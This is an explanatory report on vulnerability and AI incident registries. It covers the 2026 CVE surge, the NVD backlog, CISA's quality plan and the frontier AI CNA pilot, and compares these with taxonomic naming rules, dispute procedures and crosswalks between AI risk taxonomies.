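Cybersecurity Dive reports that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August. That is more than the entire programme issued in 2015. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli called the figure "an alarming metric". CISA's response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at once.

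The effect on quality is harder to measure. Ficorilli described the first four months of the year as full of "AI slop", meaning inaccurate reports generated with AI. Newer models produce mostly valid reports, but their mistakes are more convincing. Maintainers sometimes decide it is quicker to fix a doubtful problem than to prove it doesn't exist. If a report of such a problem gets a number, the list gains an entry for a flaw that may not be real, and every company that uses the software has to consider it.

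People inside the programme disagree about whether it can cope. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said it "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a CVE Board member who works for Intel, said she did not think it could keep up. Both could be right about different parts of the work, since CNAs can obtain identifiers automatically but people still have to work out what each flaw is.

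### The National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record often lacks the details that companies need to decide what to fix first. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each record, and its analysts add a severity score, a weakness type and a standard product name that software can match against a company's inventory. SecurityWeek calls the NVD the "source of truth" on vulnerabilities for defenders.

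Analysing entries in the NVD remained the work of one organisation, NIST, after hundreds of organisations had begun issuing identifiers. In February 2024 NIST posted a notice on the site warning of delays in its analysis, and a large backlog built up. In April 2025 it set aside entries from before 2018 so that staff could concentrate on newer ones. CISA has begun adding some of the same details to records through a project called Vulnrichment. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) reports that by August 2026 NIST was asking outside experts how AI could help repair the NVD, with replies due by 13 October.

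CVE published 18,375 records in 2020 and about 48,150 in 2025, an increase of about 162%. NIST reports that submissions to the NVD increased by 263% over the same period. The 2025 CVE total is about 262% of the 2020 total, so NIST may have reported the ratio as the increase. By either figure, the NVD's analysts had far more records to process.

The backlog makes the first version of a CNA's record much more important. NVD analysts used to fill in missing fields within days, so an incomplete record did little harm, but now it may stay incomplete for months.

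### CISA's "Quality Era"

CISA published its plan for better records in September 2026, about a year and a half after its contract with MITRE to run the programme had nearly expired. The plan describes the years of recruiting CNAs as a "Growth Era" and proposes a "Quality Era" to follow. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, sets out its four dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible measures |
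|---|---|
| Governance | Speed of decisions; conflicts of interest identified and resolved |
| Participation | Number and diversity of active CNAs |
| Infrastructure | Time the system is available; performance of its data service |
| Content of records | Share that meet set quality criteria; how often records need correcting |

CISA ties these to six lines of effort from its earlier strategy: community partnerships, government sponsorship, modernisation, transparency, data quality and the CNA of last resort. It sets no targets or deadlines for the measures.

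One of the measures, how often a CNA corrects its records, would be easy to misread. Frequent corrections might mean that the CNA is careless, or that it is better than others at listening to complaints. CISA could tell which by also checking a random sample of records that nobody has corrected.

*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes critics who mostly support the aims. Brian Fox, a co-founder of the software company Sonatype, said he would believe in a Quality Era when he could see the improvement in the data. Tom Alrich said nothing in the plan would affect the biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable product name. Alrich has a stake in the remedy because he leads an OWASP group working on one kind of product name, but the problem is real. If the record for the PDF reader gives only an informal name,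 someone at every company that might use the reader has to check by hand.

Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that many of the proposed measures can already be calculated, but CISA doesn't publish them. Without a figure for how many records meet the criteria now, nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether the plan worked. The lack of published figures also means that the evidence of the 2026 surge damaging quality is mostly testimony from people who handle the reports.

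### The pilot for frontier AI companies

In April 2026 Cerkovnik said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the programme. By early August both had temporary CNA status, which lets them assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain other organisations' software. For OpenAI, this role is separate from assigning them to flaws in its own products.

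The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires three scope checks before a company assigns a number:

1. If the product's supplier is a CNA, or the programme's list of partners names the supplier under another CNA, the AI company must not assign a number.
2. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company must work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
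3. When it contacts a supplier, the company must explain that the supplier may choose any CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA itself, the AI company can assign the number and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so.

The first check stops the AI companies from issuing identifiers for most large commercial products, since firms such as Microsoft and Cisco issue their own. That leaves mainly open-source projects and smaller suppliers, which often have the fewest people to deal with a report. For the volunteer who maintains the imaginary PDF reader, the 72 hours could fall entirely within a long weekend.

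The 72-hour rule is best understood as a limit on how long a supplier can delay the choice of issuer. The pilot separately requires the companies to notify suppliers before disclosure and to avoid exposing flaws that have no fix. But the rule's wording is "assign and publish", and it doesn't cover repairs that will take a month. The review should settle what happens in those cases.

A person must also validate each finding, and the company must provide evidence that others can reproduce, state the weakness type, check for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. It must not assign a number to a flaw that matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. These rules should keep out many of the reports Ficorilli complained about, but the pilot doesn't define "human validation", which could mean anything from an engineer reproducing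 the attack to an employee approving a summary. If the checks are thorough, they will also limit how many numbers the companies can issue.

The pilot has a six-month evaluation period, ending with a formal review, after which the programme may continue, change, expand or end the pilot. When the CVE Board discussed the pilot on 19 August, members worried about how other CNAs saw its purpose and terminology. They affirmed that it operates within the existing rules and set up a small group to look at scope, duplicates and credit for discoveries. Duplicates are a particular risk because two companies can run similar models on the same public code. Credit becomes contentious when a model finds something that a human researcher has already reported privately.

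The companies had their status by early August, so the six months should end by early February 2027. Until then, only indirect figures are available. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVE entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, but that counts flaws Anthropic discovered, regardless of who issued the CVE number. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives selected organisations access to its models to look for flaws. These partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That is more than the number of entries added to the whole CVE list in 2026 by mid-November. Many of those flaws may have no public record yet because they are in private software or still waiting for a fix. But if even a third of them eventually need CVE numbers, CNAs will have more than 40,000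 extra records to write.

### Registering the names of fungi and animals

Biologists combine a central register with many contributors differently. Any biologist may name a new species without being assigned a scope. Since 1 January 2013, the code for plants, algae and fungi has required anyone naming a new fungus to get an identifier from a recognised repository and publish it with the description. The main repositories are MycoBank, Index Fungorum and Fungal Names. A name published without an identifier has no standing under the code, so other mycologists can ignore it.

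The repositories record that someone intends to name a fungus, and later where the description appeared. They don't judge whether the fungus is really a new species, so registration is quick and a mycologist who disagrees with a colleague's classification has no reason to stay out of the register.

Zoologists have a weaker rule. When the ICZN first accepted electronic publication in 2012, it made registration in ZooBank, its register, compulsory for electronic works only. The author or publisher must register the work before publication and include evidence of this in the text. Printed works need not be registered, so ZooBank is an incomplete list of new animal names, and someone checking whether a name is already in use must still search the printed literature.

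The fungal rule is easy to enforce because authors want the names they propose to be recognised. Security researchers have a similar but weaker motive to register flaws, since customers and employers take a flaw more seriously when it has a CVE number. A company whose chatbot has harmed someone has the opposite motive, and would benefit from a rule that unregistered incidents aren't recognised.

### What a numbering system for AI incidents would need

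Organisations that number AI incidents would need scopes that don't overlap, and CVE's method of dividing scopes by product won't work well. A software product usually has one supplier, but an AI incident can involve a developer, a company using the system and the people it harmed. OpenAI and Hugging Face could each have claimed the right to number the July 2026 break-in. For the Schwartz affair, OpenAI, a law firm and perhaps a court could have claimed it.

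Dividing incidents by the country where the harm occurred would work better, because regulators already work within national borders and outsiders can usually find out where someone was harmed. Online incidents that affect several countries would go to a single international issuer. Some overlap would remain, so every issuer should have to search the others' entries before assigning a number, as the frontier pilot requires. That search would need the date, place and system name, which the OECD's schema leaves optional.

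The AI Incident Database is the obvious candidate for issuer of last resort because anyone can submit to it, but it has only two incident editors. MITRE's experience suggests that their workload would not shrink as other issuers joined. The issuer of last resort would probably have to assign a larger share of identifiers than in CVE, because so few AI companies have a reason to number their own incidents.

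The system must also be able to number incidents that the responsible company won't report. There is a precedent in CVE, where VulnCheck works with Shadowserver, an organisation that watches for attacks on the internet, to number flaws that attackers are exploiting but nobody has registered. An issuer of AI incident numbers could likewise act on court papers, news reports or a victim's evidence. It could give the company a few days to add facts, as the pilot gives suppliers 72 hours, but the company should not be able to block the number. The number would mean only that people are discussing a particular event, and the record could describe the harm as alleged.

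Reserved numbers could help with confidential reports. When a company reports an incident to California's authorities, the public may never see the details. An official could reserve a number on the day the report arrives and pass it to the company and any other regulator involved. If a newspaper uncovered the incident a year later, the authorities could confirm its number, so analysts would not count it twice.

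People still need a reason to request identifiers. Journals could require them in any paper that discusses an AI incident, much as the code for naming fungi requires one with every new name, and insurers could ask for them on claims. Researchers and claimants would then request identifiers whether or not the company had reported anything.

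## Resolving duplicate names and disputed entries

A steward has to settle four kinds of dispute. People may use two names for one thing, as they roughly do with "hallucination" and "confabulation", or one name for two things. Someone may argue that an entry should not exist, because the event never happened or the supposed flaw is harmless. Or everyone may accept the entry but disagree about its contents. Biologists have dealt with conflicts over names for well over a century, while the CVE Program has more experience with conflicts over entries.

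### Two names for one thing

A zoologist who merges two named species normally has to use the older name. ICZN's *Article 23. Principle of Priority* sets out this rule and its exceptions. The rule is easy to apply because the dates are in print, and zoologists don't have to argue about which name is better. Nobody, including the person who coined it, can reject a valid name for being inappropriate.

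Priority needs a fixed starting date, because otherwise someone could keep finding older names in older books. The animal code excludes names published before 1 January 1758, the date it assigns to the tenth edition of Carl Linnaeus's *Systema Naturae*.

Even with a starting date, a forgotten name from an obscure book could displace one that every textbook uses. ICZN therefore says that priority is meant to promote stability, and zoologists must keep the younger name if two conditions hold:

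1. Nobody has used the older name as valid since 1899.
2. In the past 50 years, at least 10 authors have used the younger name in at least 25 works, spread over at least 10 years.

The centipede name *Scolopendra oraniensis* passed this test in 2024. *Taxonomic and nomenclatural reassessment of the Iberian Peninsula's nomina obscura* examined a neglected name from 1820, *Scolopendra viridipes*. The researchers collected four matching specimens from two places in Valencia and chose one as a replacement type. It had the same diagnostic features as the type specimens of *S. oraniensis*, named in 1846, so they concluded that both names referred to one species. The older name, *viridipes*, would normally take priority, but nobody had used it as valid since 1899 and *oraniensis* had enough recent use, so they kept *oraniensis*. If someone later shows that there are two species, both names will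 be valid.

If even one zoologist had used *viridipes* as the valid name in 1905, the authors could not have set it aside themselves. They would have had to apply to the ICZN, which can use its "plenary power" to suspend the code's rules in a particular case if following them would threaten stability or cause confusion. Zoologists keep using the younger name while the commission considers the case. The commission needs this power partly because the rules are slow to change. The current edition of the code took more than ten years of discussion, according to ICZN (1999).

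*Typical and less typical types*, a 2004 mailing list post, traces the test to a "50-year rule" in the 1961 edition. A later version required only five authors and ten publications.

As written, the test would never protect an AI term, because AI researchers coined their vocabulary after 1899. A steward could keep the test's structure but shorten its periods. For example, it might keep the newer of two terms if no maintained list had used the older one for five years and at least ten organisations had used the newer one. Those figures would be as arbitrary as the zoologists', but they would be useful because the steward would choose them before knowing whose term would lose.

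### One name for two things

Zoologists call identical names for different animals homonyms, and the older use normally keeps the name. *Status of the new genera in Gistel's "Die Insecten-Doubletten aus der Sammlung"* examines both kinds of conflict in a beetle catalogue from 1834. Gistel's name *Berecyntha* was two years older than *Aulacochilus* but failed the numerical test, and the study gives its evidence in an appendix. Gistel also named a beetle genus *Geophilus*, but another zoologist had given that name to a genus of centipedes in 1814, so the beetles could not keep it.

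Replacing a homonym can create a new duplicate if nobody checks the history. *Replacement names for junior homonyms in ants (Hymenoptera, Formicidae)* gives the case of *Anochetus jacobsoni*, a name that one author gave to an ant in 1911 and another gave to a different ant in 1939. A third author renamed the second ant in 1941, but zoologists overlooked the new name, and someone needlessly renamed the ant again in 1971.

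OWASP's label "LLM09" is a homonym in this sense when used without its year, because it has referred to three different risks. Under the zoologists' rule, it would still mean "Overreliance", and the later risks in ninth place would have needed other labels. A steward can prevent most such conflicts by never reusing a label, even after withdrawing its entry.

### Who keeps a famous name when a group splits

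Botanists faced a harder problem with *Acacia*, a genus of more than a thousand species. Genetic studies showed that these did not form a single natural group, so botanists proposed splitting them into several genera. Under the ordinary rules, the name *Acacia* would have stayed with the type species, a thorn tree found in Africa and Asia, and about 160 related species. Roughly a thousand others, nearly all Australian wattles, would have become *Racosperma*.

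In 2003 two Australian botanists proposed moving the type of *Acacia* to an Australian species. The expert committees agreed, and the proposal went to the International Botanical Congress in Vienna in 2005. About 55% of the votes were against it, but the organisers required 60% to overturn a committee's recommendation, so it passed. Opponents argued that a change to the type should have needed 60% support. The next congress, in Melbourne in 2011, upheld the result. Many of Africa's best-known acacias now have the scientific name *Vachellia* or *Senegalia*.

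The change saved about a thousand species from renaming, which is a strong argument for it if names should be stable. But the losing side had followed the rules, and the result depended on which side had to reach 60%. Before a contested case arises, a steward should decide which side must reach the threshold and write that rule plainly. *Report on botanical nomenclature*, the record of the Vienna session, quotes the botanist Brummitt complaining, in a debate on another article, that a rule clear to a few experts was not clear to the average reader.

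Maintainers of an AI vocabulary would face the same problem if they split "hallucination" and the name stayed with invented sources because its reference, Incident 541, was a case of that kind. If most companies used the word for all other kinds of false statements, a steward following the *Acacia* precedent would move the name to that larger group by choosing a new reference incident. Fewer documents would need changing, but the policy of any company that had relied on the original reference would change meaning.

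### Valid names that people refuse to use

Raymond Hoser, an Australian snake handler, has named hundreds of reptile groups in the *Australasian Journal of Herpetology*, which he publishes himself. In 2009 he named a group of African spitting cobras *Spracklandus*. Later that year three other herpetologists named the same group *Afronaja*. Hoser's critics said he published without proper peer review or enough evidence. In 2013 a group of them urged colleagues not to use his names, and many herpetologists still write *Afronaja*.

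Hoser asked the ICZN to confirm that his name *Spracklandus* and his journal met the code's requirements. Its ruling, *Opinion 2468 (Case 3601)* (2021), found no basis in the code for treating the name as unavailable or the journal's first 24 issues as unpublished. But the commission "declined to use its powers to confirm what is obvious". It also said it could not consider the code's ethical guidance in its rulings.

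The code therefore favours *Spracklandus* for anyone who accepts the group, but the boycott continues. Wider use of *Afronaja* can't give it precedence under the numerical test, because the test also requires that the older name not have been used as valid after 1899, and Hoser used it in 2009. To have *Afronaja* take precedence, his opponents would have to ask the commission to suspend the rules.

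The commission's restraint is defensible, because judging the quality of research or the conduct of authors would draw it into scientific arguments that the code leaves to zoologists. But this restraint lets a person who publishes quickly and in bulk claim names ahead of people who take more care. A company could do the same in AI by publishing a list of several hundred "risks" with little evidence for any of them, and a steward that used priority alone would have to accept the names. The steward could avoid this by requiring a definition and a documented example before a term gains priority, since an editor can check for both without judging the company's motives.

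### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

If the steward chooses the term that was used first, it would probably be "hallucination", but that depends on which uses the steward counts. By 2000, computer-vision researchers were using the word for deliberately adding plausible detail to blurred pictures of faces. By 2018, translation researchers were using it for fluent output that had little to do with the source text. "Confabulation" appeared in neural-network research by the mid-2000s as the name of a proposed mechanism of thought.

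The steward has to decide which uses of "hallucination" refer to the same thing before it can compare dates. If the earliest use in any sense counts, the image technique keeps the name and chatbot errors need another. If only uses for false text count, "hallucination" is the older term for the error. The steward could simplify the search by choosing a starting date, such as the first edition of its list, and ignoring everything earlier.

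"Confabulation" describes a chatbot citing nonexistent cases more closely than "hallucination" does, even though "hallucination" was used first. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, while confabulation is the unintended filling of gaps in memory with invented material. NIST objects to the human associations of "hallucination", but "confabulation" has them too, and the objection wouldn't count under the animal code.

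Common usage also favours "hallucination", so a steward has little reason to replace it. The steward could list "confabulation" as a synonym so that searches for either term find the same entries. But NIST's and IBM's definitions cover different errors, so the two terms are only partial synonyms, and the priority rule applies only to full synonyms.

### How CVE hears a dispute

Anyone can dispute a CVE record. The CVE Program (2022) laid out the procedure in its first dispute policy. The objector wrote to the CNA responsible for the product, which had three business days to acknowledge the complaint and five more to decide. If the CNA needed an extension of more than 15 business days, the objector could go to its root. Appeals went from the root to the top-level root and then to the Council of Roots, which could take the case or let the decision stand. There was no further appeal.

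Participants complained that the process was a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). The CVE Board ordered a review in July 2024. The draft went back to a working group the next spring because of one Board member's comments (CVE Program, 2025), and the Board approved the new policy that July. Objectors can still appeal. VulDB, a vulnerability database that issues CVE numbers, tells anyone who disagrees with its decisions to take the matter to MITRE (*CNA Rules*).

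A dispute can end with the record corrected, marked as disputed or rejected. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* explains that "rejected" is a state of the record, while "disputed" is a tag that may be temporary or indefinite. A rejected number stays on the list with an explanation but no longer refers to a valid entry. CNAs reject numbers when they find there was no vulnerability, or that two numbers cover the same one. A disputed record remains in force, with a note explaining the disagreement. VulDB makes the same distinction in its own database, adding the objector's reasoning to the public entry if the objection is reasonable and revoking the entry if the entry was entirely wrong.

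Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA that merges two duplicate numbers should consider how widely each is known and used as well as when it was published, so the older number isn't always kept. This has much the same effect as the zoologists' exception but requires no counting. If the AI Incident Database found it had given the Schwartz affair a second number, it should keep 541 even if the other were a day older, because court papers and articles may already cite 541.

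### The curl and Linux cases

In August 2023 a CVE record, CVE-2020-19909, appeared for a bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that its developers had fixed in 2019. If a user set curl to wait an enormous number of seconds before retrying a failed transfer, it miscalculated and could retry much too soon. Nobody had consulted the developers before the record appeared. The National Vulnerability Database first gave the bug a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

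Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained publicly that this was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The database later cut the score to 3.3, and the CVE record gained a "disputed" tag. According to its note, the overflow happens only if the user wants curl to wait for weeks or longer. But the record remained, because someone could still argue that rapid retries might overload another computer.

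The security company ThreatDown warns that many vulnerability scanners miss or ignore the tag, so staff waste time on problems that aren't real. The CVE Program requires its members to show the tag and the explanation whenever they display a record, but that rule doesn't cover every scanner maker.

Curl became a CNA in 2024, which let its developers decide first whether a flaw in their software should get a CVE number. By June 2026 they had published 57 CVEs. Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* describes the first challenge to one of their refusals. Curl incorrectly checked whether a website's security certificate matched its address, but only when the address began with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The developers fixed the mistake in December 2025 and decided the risk was too small to justify a number.

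The person who reported the bug took the case to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for the developers' reasons again on 28 May and 15 June. It agreed with curl on 24 June, 134 days after its first message. Stenberg commented sarcastically on the repeated requests.

Stenberg's main argument for refusing is that every CVE number creates work for security teams around the world, since he estimates that curl has about 30 billion installations. That concern is reasonable, but the CVE rules don't list it as a ground for refusal, and CNAs are supposed to issue a number when they remain unsure. MITRE avoided the question by accepting that the bug was not a vulnerability, because an attacker would already need privileged access to the user's machine.

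The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also became a CNA in 2024. Unlike curl's developers, they assign a number to almost any fix that might affect security, because a kernel bug that is harmless on one machine may be exploitable on another. They now issue thousands of numbers a year. Users can't infer from the totals that Linux is less secure than curl, because the two projects use very different thresholds for assigning numbers.

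Both projects gained control over numbers that outsiders had previously issued for their code. This works fairly well for open-source software because anyone can read the code and check the decision. An AI company with the same control over incidents involving its products would judge evidence that outsiders can't see, and would have more to lose from an entry. The editors who created an AI incident record should therefore hear objections first, and objectors should then be able to appeal to people outside both the company and the database.

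### The 2026 debate over dispute policy

The CVE list contains few signs of disputes. CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), grouping records by the year in their CVE number.

| Year | Records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after a dispute | Other rejections after publication | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 17 | 69 | 126 |
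| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 82 | 108 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 18 | 85 | 120 |

Across the three years, 468 records were disputed, or about one in 240, and CVE eventually rejected a quarter of them. For 2024 the share rejected was 44%, so a disputed tag is a poor guide to whether CVE will eventually reject a record.

Beardsley offers two plausible explanations for the low number of disputes. Most records may be sound, or the process may be so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. The counts can't show which is right. They also leave out cases like curl's in 2026, where the CNA refused to issue a number, so there was no record to tag. But MITRE says disputes over published records are more common than those at that earlier stage.

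On 7 January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a vendor's CNA did not consider a reported problem to be a vulnerability. A second CNA disputed this on behalf of the researcher and eventually published the record itself. Members agreed that clearer explanations of such decisions would prevent misunderstandings, including one about deadlines. The Board heard that the 72 hours a CNA has to issue a number begin only once someone has decided that a vulnerability exists, not when the CNA receives the report, as many people believed.

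The rules that took effect in August have not removed the confusion. They require a root to step in if a CNA fails to respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, and a researcher could reasonably assume that the 72 hours start with the request.

The Board also found that organisations handled disputes in long email threads, which made it hard to follow a case or look up its history. Several participants wanted a shared tracking system. With one, the curl project probably would not have had to explain its position three times, but members accepted that software alone could not resolve disagreements about what counts as a vulnerability.

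Some records may stay disputed permanently. In October 2025, some members of the CVE Board suggested that a group with varied perspectives should make the final decision on disputed records. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let users decide how to respond. The Board has also considered a public tracker for corrections and a separate label for whether anyone has validated a flaw. The label would be useful because "disputed" currently covers both claims that nobody has reproduced and real bugs whose importance is in doubt.

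CVE's researchers have been testing a "dibs" procedure to reduce duplicates for flaws that become public without a number. The CVE Board describes it as a way to settle competing claims between CNAs while issuing numbers quickly.

Showing both sides of a dispute works better for software flaws than for AI incidents. A company can test whether a disputed flaw affects its own systems, but a reader of an incident database usually has no way to find out what happened. Disputed entries also make statistics harder to interpret. The maintainer of an AI incident database could keep both accounts and publish totals with and without the disputed entries.

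### When a company contests an AI incident

A company's denial doesn't remove an entry from the AI Incident Database, because the database includes allegations. The database can add the company's public response to the entry, alongside the news reports. To have the entry removed, the company would need to show that the entry doesn't meet the editors' criteria, for instance because no AI system was involved. The same editors who accepted the entry would normally review that evidence.

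The OECD says the entries in its monitor do not represent its official views. A company that objects to the news story behind an entry has to persuade the outlet to correct it. But the monitor's software can also make mistakes when it summarizes or classifies an accurate article. The outlet cannot correct those mistakes, so the company needs a way to reach someone at the OECD who can.

CVE's distinction between disputed and rejected entries would help in both collections. Suppose a bank's chatbot reportedly gave a customer false advice about a loan. If the bank proves that an employee wrote the message, the steward should reject the entry but keep its number and explain the rejection, so that anyone following an old citation learns what happened. If the bank says only that the customer misread the advice, the steward should keep the entry, tag it as disputed and add the bank's explanation.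 If the bank accepts the facts but objects to the category "misinformation", the steward can change the category or record both opinions.

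## Mapping one taxonomy onto another

Organisations can keep their own risk categories and still compare results if somebody writes a crosswalk that maps one set to another. Crosswalks are the usual way to reconcile AI taxonomies because nobody has to give up a list that their staff, software and contracts already use. For example, a hospital that records AI risks under NIST's headings can use a crosswalk to find OWASP's advice on the same problems.

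The work of mapping every taxonomy to every other grows quickly with the number of taxonomies. The 74 that Slattery and colleagues collected would need a table for each pair, or 74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 tables. If the maintainers of each taxonomy map it to one common list, called a hub, 74 tables are enough. Mann and Christey made the same argument for CVE in 1999.

Their hub could match entries exactly because two databases that listed the phf flaw were describing the same piece of code. AI risk categories rarely match exactly, and a hub can replace 2,701 tables with 74 only when they do.

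### Five kinds of match

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a standard for describing vocabularies. The *SKOS Reference* defines five relations between categories in different lists.

| Relation | What it means | Can it be chained? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People can almost certainly swap the two categories in a wide range of searches | Yes |
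| Close match | People can swap them in some searches | No |
| Broad match | The category in the other list is broader | No |
| Narrow match | The category in the other list is narrower | No |
| Related match | The two are associated, but neither contains the other | No |

Software can catch some mistakes in a crosswalk. SKOS does not allow two categories to be both an exact match and a broad match, for instance, so a program can reject a table with both. But SKOS does allow circles, so a table that lists A as broader than B and B as broader than A would pass. A program also can't check whether a match is true, because that depends on what the definitions mean.

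### Why close matches can't be chained

If category A matches B exactly and B matches C exactly, a program can conclude that A matches C. W3C did not extend this rule to close matches, to avoid "compound errors". Suppose each category contains 100 incidents, and B shares 80 with A and 80 with C. A and C might then share only 60. After five such links, the first and last categories might share no incidents.

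This can happen with real AI lists, even when each link is defensible:

1. NIST has a category called "Human-AI Configuration", which includes people relying too much on AI. The nearest MIT subdomain is "Overreliance and unsafe use".
2. MIT's subdomain is close to "Overreliance", the ninth entry in OWASP's 2024 list.
3. In 2025 OWASP put "Misinformation" in ninth place instead, and the new entry still discusses overreliance.
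4. OWASP's "Misinformation" is close to NIST's "Confabulation".

The chain starts at one of the twelve risks on NIST's list and ends at another. One is about how people treat a machine, and the other is about what the machine produces.

A hub has the same weakness, because two taxonomies that are each a close match to the hub are still two links apart, and those links can't show how the taxonomies relate to each other. A reader can use the hub to find where to look in the other taxonomy, which is often enough. Anyone who wants to add up incidents from both still has to compare the two taxonomies directly.

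### "Confabulation" in three taxonomies

NIST defines confabulation twice. The short definition, in its list of risks, covers confidently stated false content that may mislead users. The fuller definition also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output.

The nearest MIT subdomain is 3.1, "False or misleading information", which covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information. The nearest OWASP entry is LLM09:2025, "Misinformation", which covers false or misleading output from language models that appears credible. Read strictly, the three definitions differ on some simple cases.

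| Case | NIST: Confabulation | MIT: 3.1 | OWASP: LLM09:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents court cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot asked for 100 words writes an accurate summary of 300 | Yes | No | No |
| An image generator draws a medical diagram with a bone missing | Yes | Yes | No |
| A news feed's algorithm spreads a false story that a person wrote | No | Yes | No |
| A coding assistant suggests a real but insecure software library | Only if it says the library is safe | Only if it says the library is safe | Yes |

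None of the three pairs is an exact match.

| From | To | Best relation | What the translation loses | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: Confabulation | MIT: 3.1 | Close match | Output that ignores the prompt or contradicts itself without misinforming anyone | False information that AI spreads but didn't generate |
| NIST: Confabulation | OWASP: LLM09:2025 | Close match | The same, plus errors in images and other media | Insecure code; overreliance, which NIST treats separately |
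| MIT: 3.1 | OWASP: LLM09:2025 | Narrow match, with an exception | False information from anything other than a language model | Insecure code, which is the exception |

The match between NIST's "Confabulation" and MIT's subdomain 3.1 depends on which NIST definition the mapper uses. Under the short definition, everything in "Confabulation" falls within 3.1, so it would be a broad match. Under the fuller definition, the overlong summary falls outside 3.1, so "close" is the best available description. A careful mapper would add a related match to MIT's subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", which better fits a system that doesn't follow instructions.

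SKOS has no relation for two categories that overlap when each also covers something the other doesn't. Mappers have to call this a close match, the term they would also use for two nearly identical categories. Set theory describes this case better because two sets can intersect without either containing the other. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) uses a set-based method from NIST to link the agency's generative AI risk document to a catalogue of security controls.

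How much the losses matter depends on the task. A hospital worried about confabulated summaries of patient records, one of NIST's examples, can use advice from OWASP's entry, such as retrieving facts from a trusted database and having trained people check the output. But if the hospital reported its confabulation count to someone who uses OWASP's list, the total would include the overlong summary and omit the insecure library.

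### How mappers find their matches

Slattery and colleagues built MIT's hub by copying each risk from the lists into a database, with a quotation and page number. They then used best-fit framework synthesis to classify the risks. They chose the existing classification that suited the risks best, sorted the risks into it, and changed its categories whenever a risk didn't fit. They repeated this until the categories worked for the whole database.

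The team made two taxonomies because it could not map the broad causes in some lists, such as "Diffusion of responsibility", to the narrower entries in others, such as "Noisy Training Data". The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether they occur before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy divides seven subject areas, such as misinformation, into 24 subdomains.

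The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation. This stops them from attributing claims to a source that it didn't make, but it leaves gaps where a source is vague. In the version covering 65 lists, they coded 31% of risks as "other" for intent and 25% as "other" for timing.

MIT's database works as a crosswalk because a user can filter it by subdomain and see every source's entries. But entries in the same subdomain don't necessarily describe the same risk. For example, wrong medical advice and a false news story could both be in subdomain 3.1.

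Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, maps the 70 subcategories of its taxonomy directly to 18 laws, standards and other taxonomies, and labels each link with a SKOS relation (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*). The entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has nine close matches, one broad match and no exact matches.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that IBM researchers built to make such links easier to use. The software connects nine taxonomies, including those of NIST, MIT and IBM. A user describes a planned AI system, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and a language model suggests which risks apply. The user reviews the suggestions and can select one, such as "Confabulation", to see its definition, related risks in other taxonomies, and ways to test for it or reduce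 it. In this review, the user checks whether a risk applies to the chatbot, but not whether the links between the taxonomies are right.

Another approach is to give everyone the same form for describing a risk. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), from Trinity College Dublin, has slots for a system's purpose, its users, the people it affects, its risks and the measures that control them. A companion list, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies standard terms for the slots. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) uses AIRO to describe Uber's facial recognition check, which failed to recognise some drivers and led to unfair dismissals. Two organisations could compare such descriptions even if one filed the case under discrimination and the other under reliability. However, filling in all the slots takes much longer than choosing a category.

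Crosswalks between whole governance frameworks are harder, because the documents differ in kind. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compare several frameworks under the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) builds a new structure to connect the NIST framework, the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Dhiman extracted the roles, duties and controls from each document, matched them, and grouped them into eight areas of governance. For example, Dhiman groups ISO's clauses on leadership with NIST's "govern" function and the Act's duties for providers.

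### Whether the matches are right

NIST publishes a list of crosswalks to its framework, many of them written by outsiders. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* requires each listed crosswalk to map the framework to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the framework accurately, and not advertise a product or service. Staff check submissions against these requirements, but NIST doesn't endorse the other resource. The accuracy requirement covers only NIST's framework, so a crosswalk could misrepresent the other document and still qualify.

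The other projects have had different kinds of checks, which also leave important questions open.

| Project | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Authors of the source lists suggested missing documents | Whether each risk is in the right subdomain |
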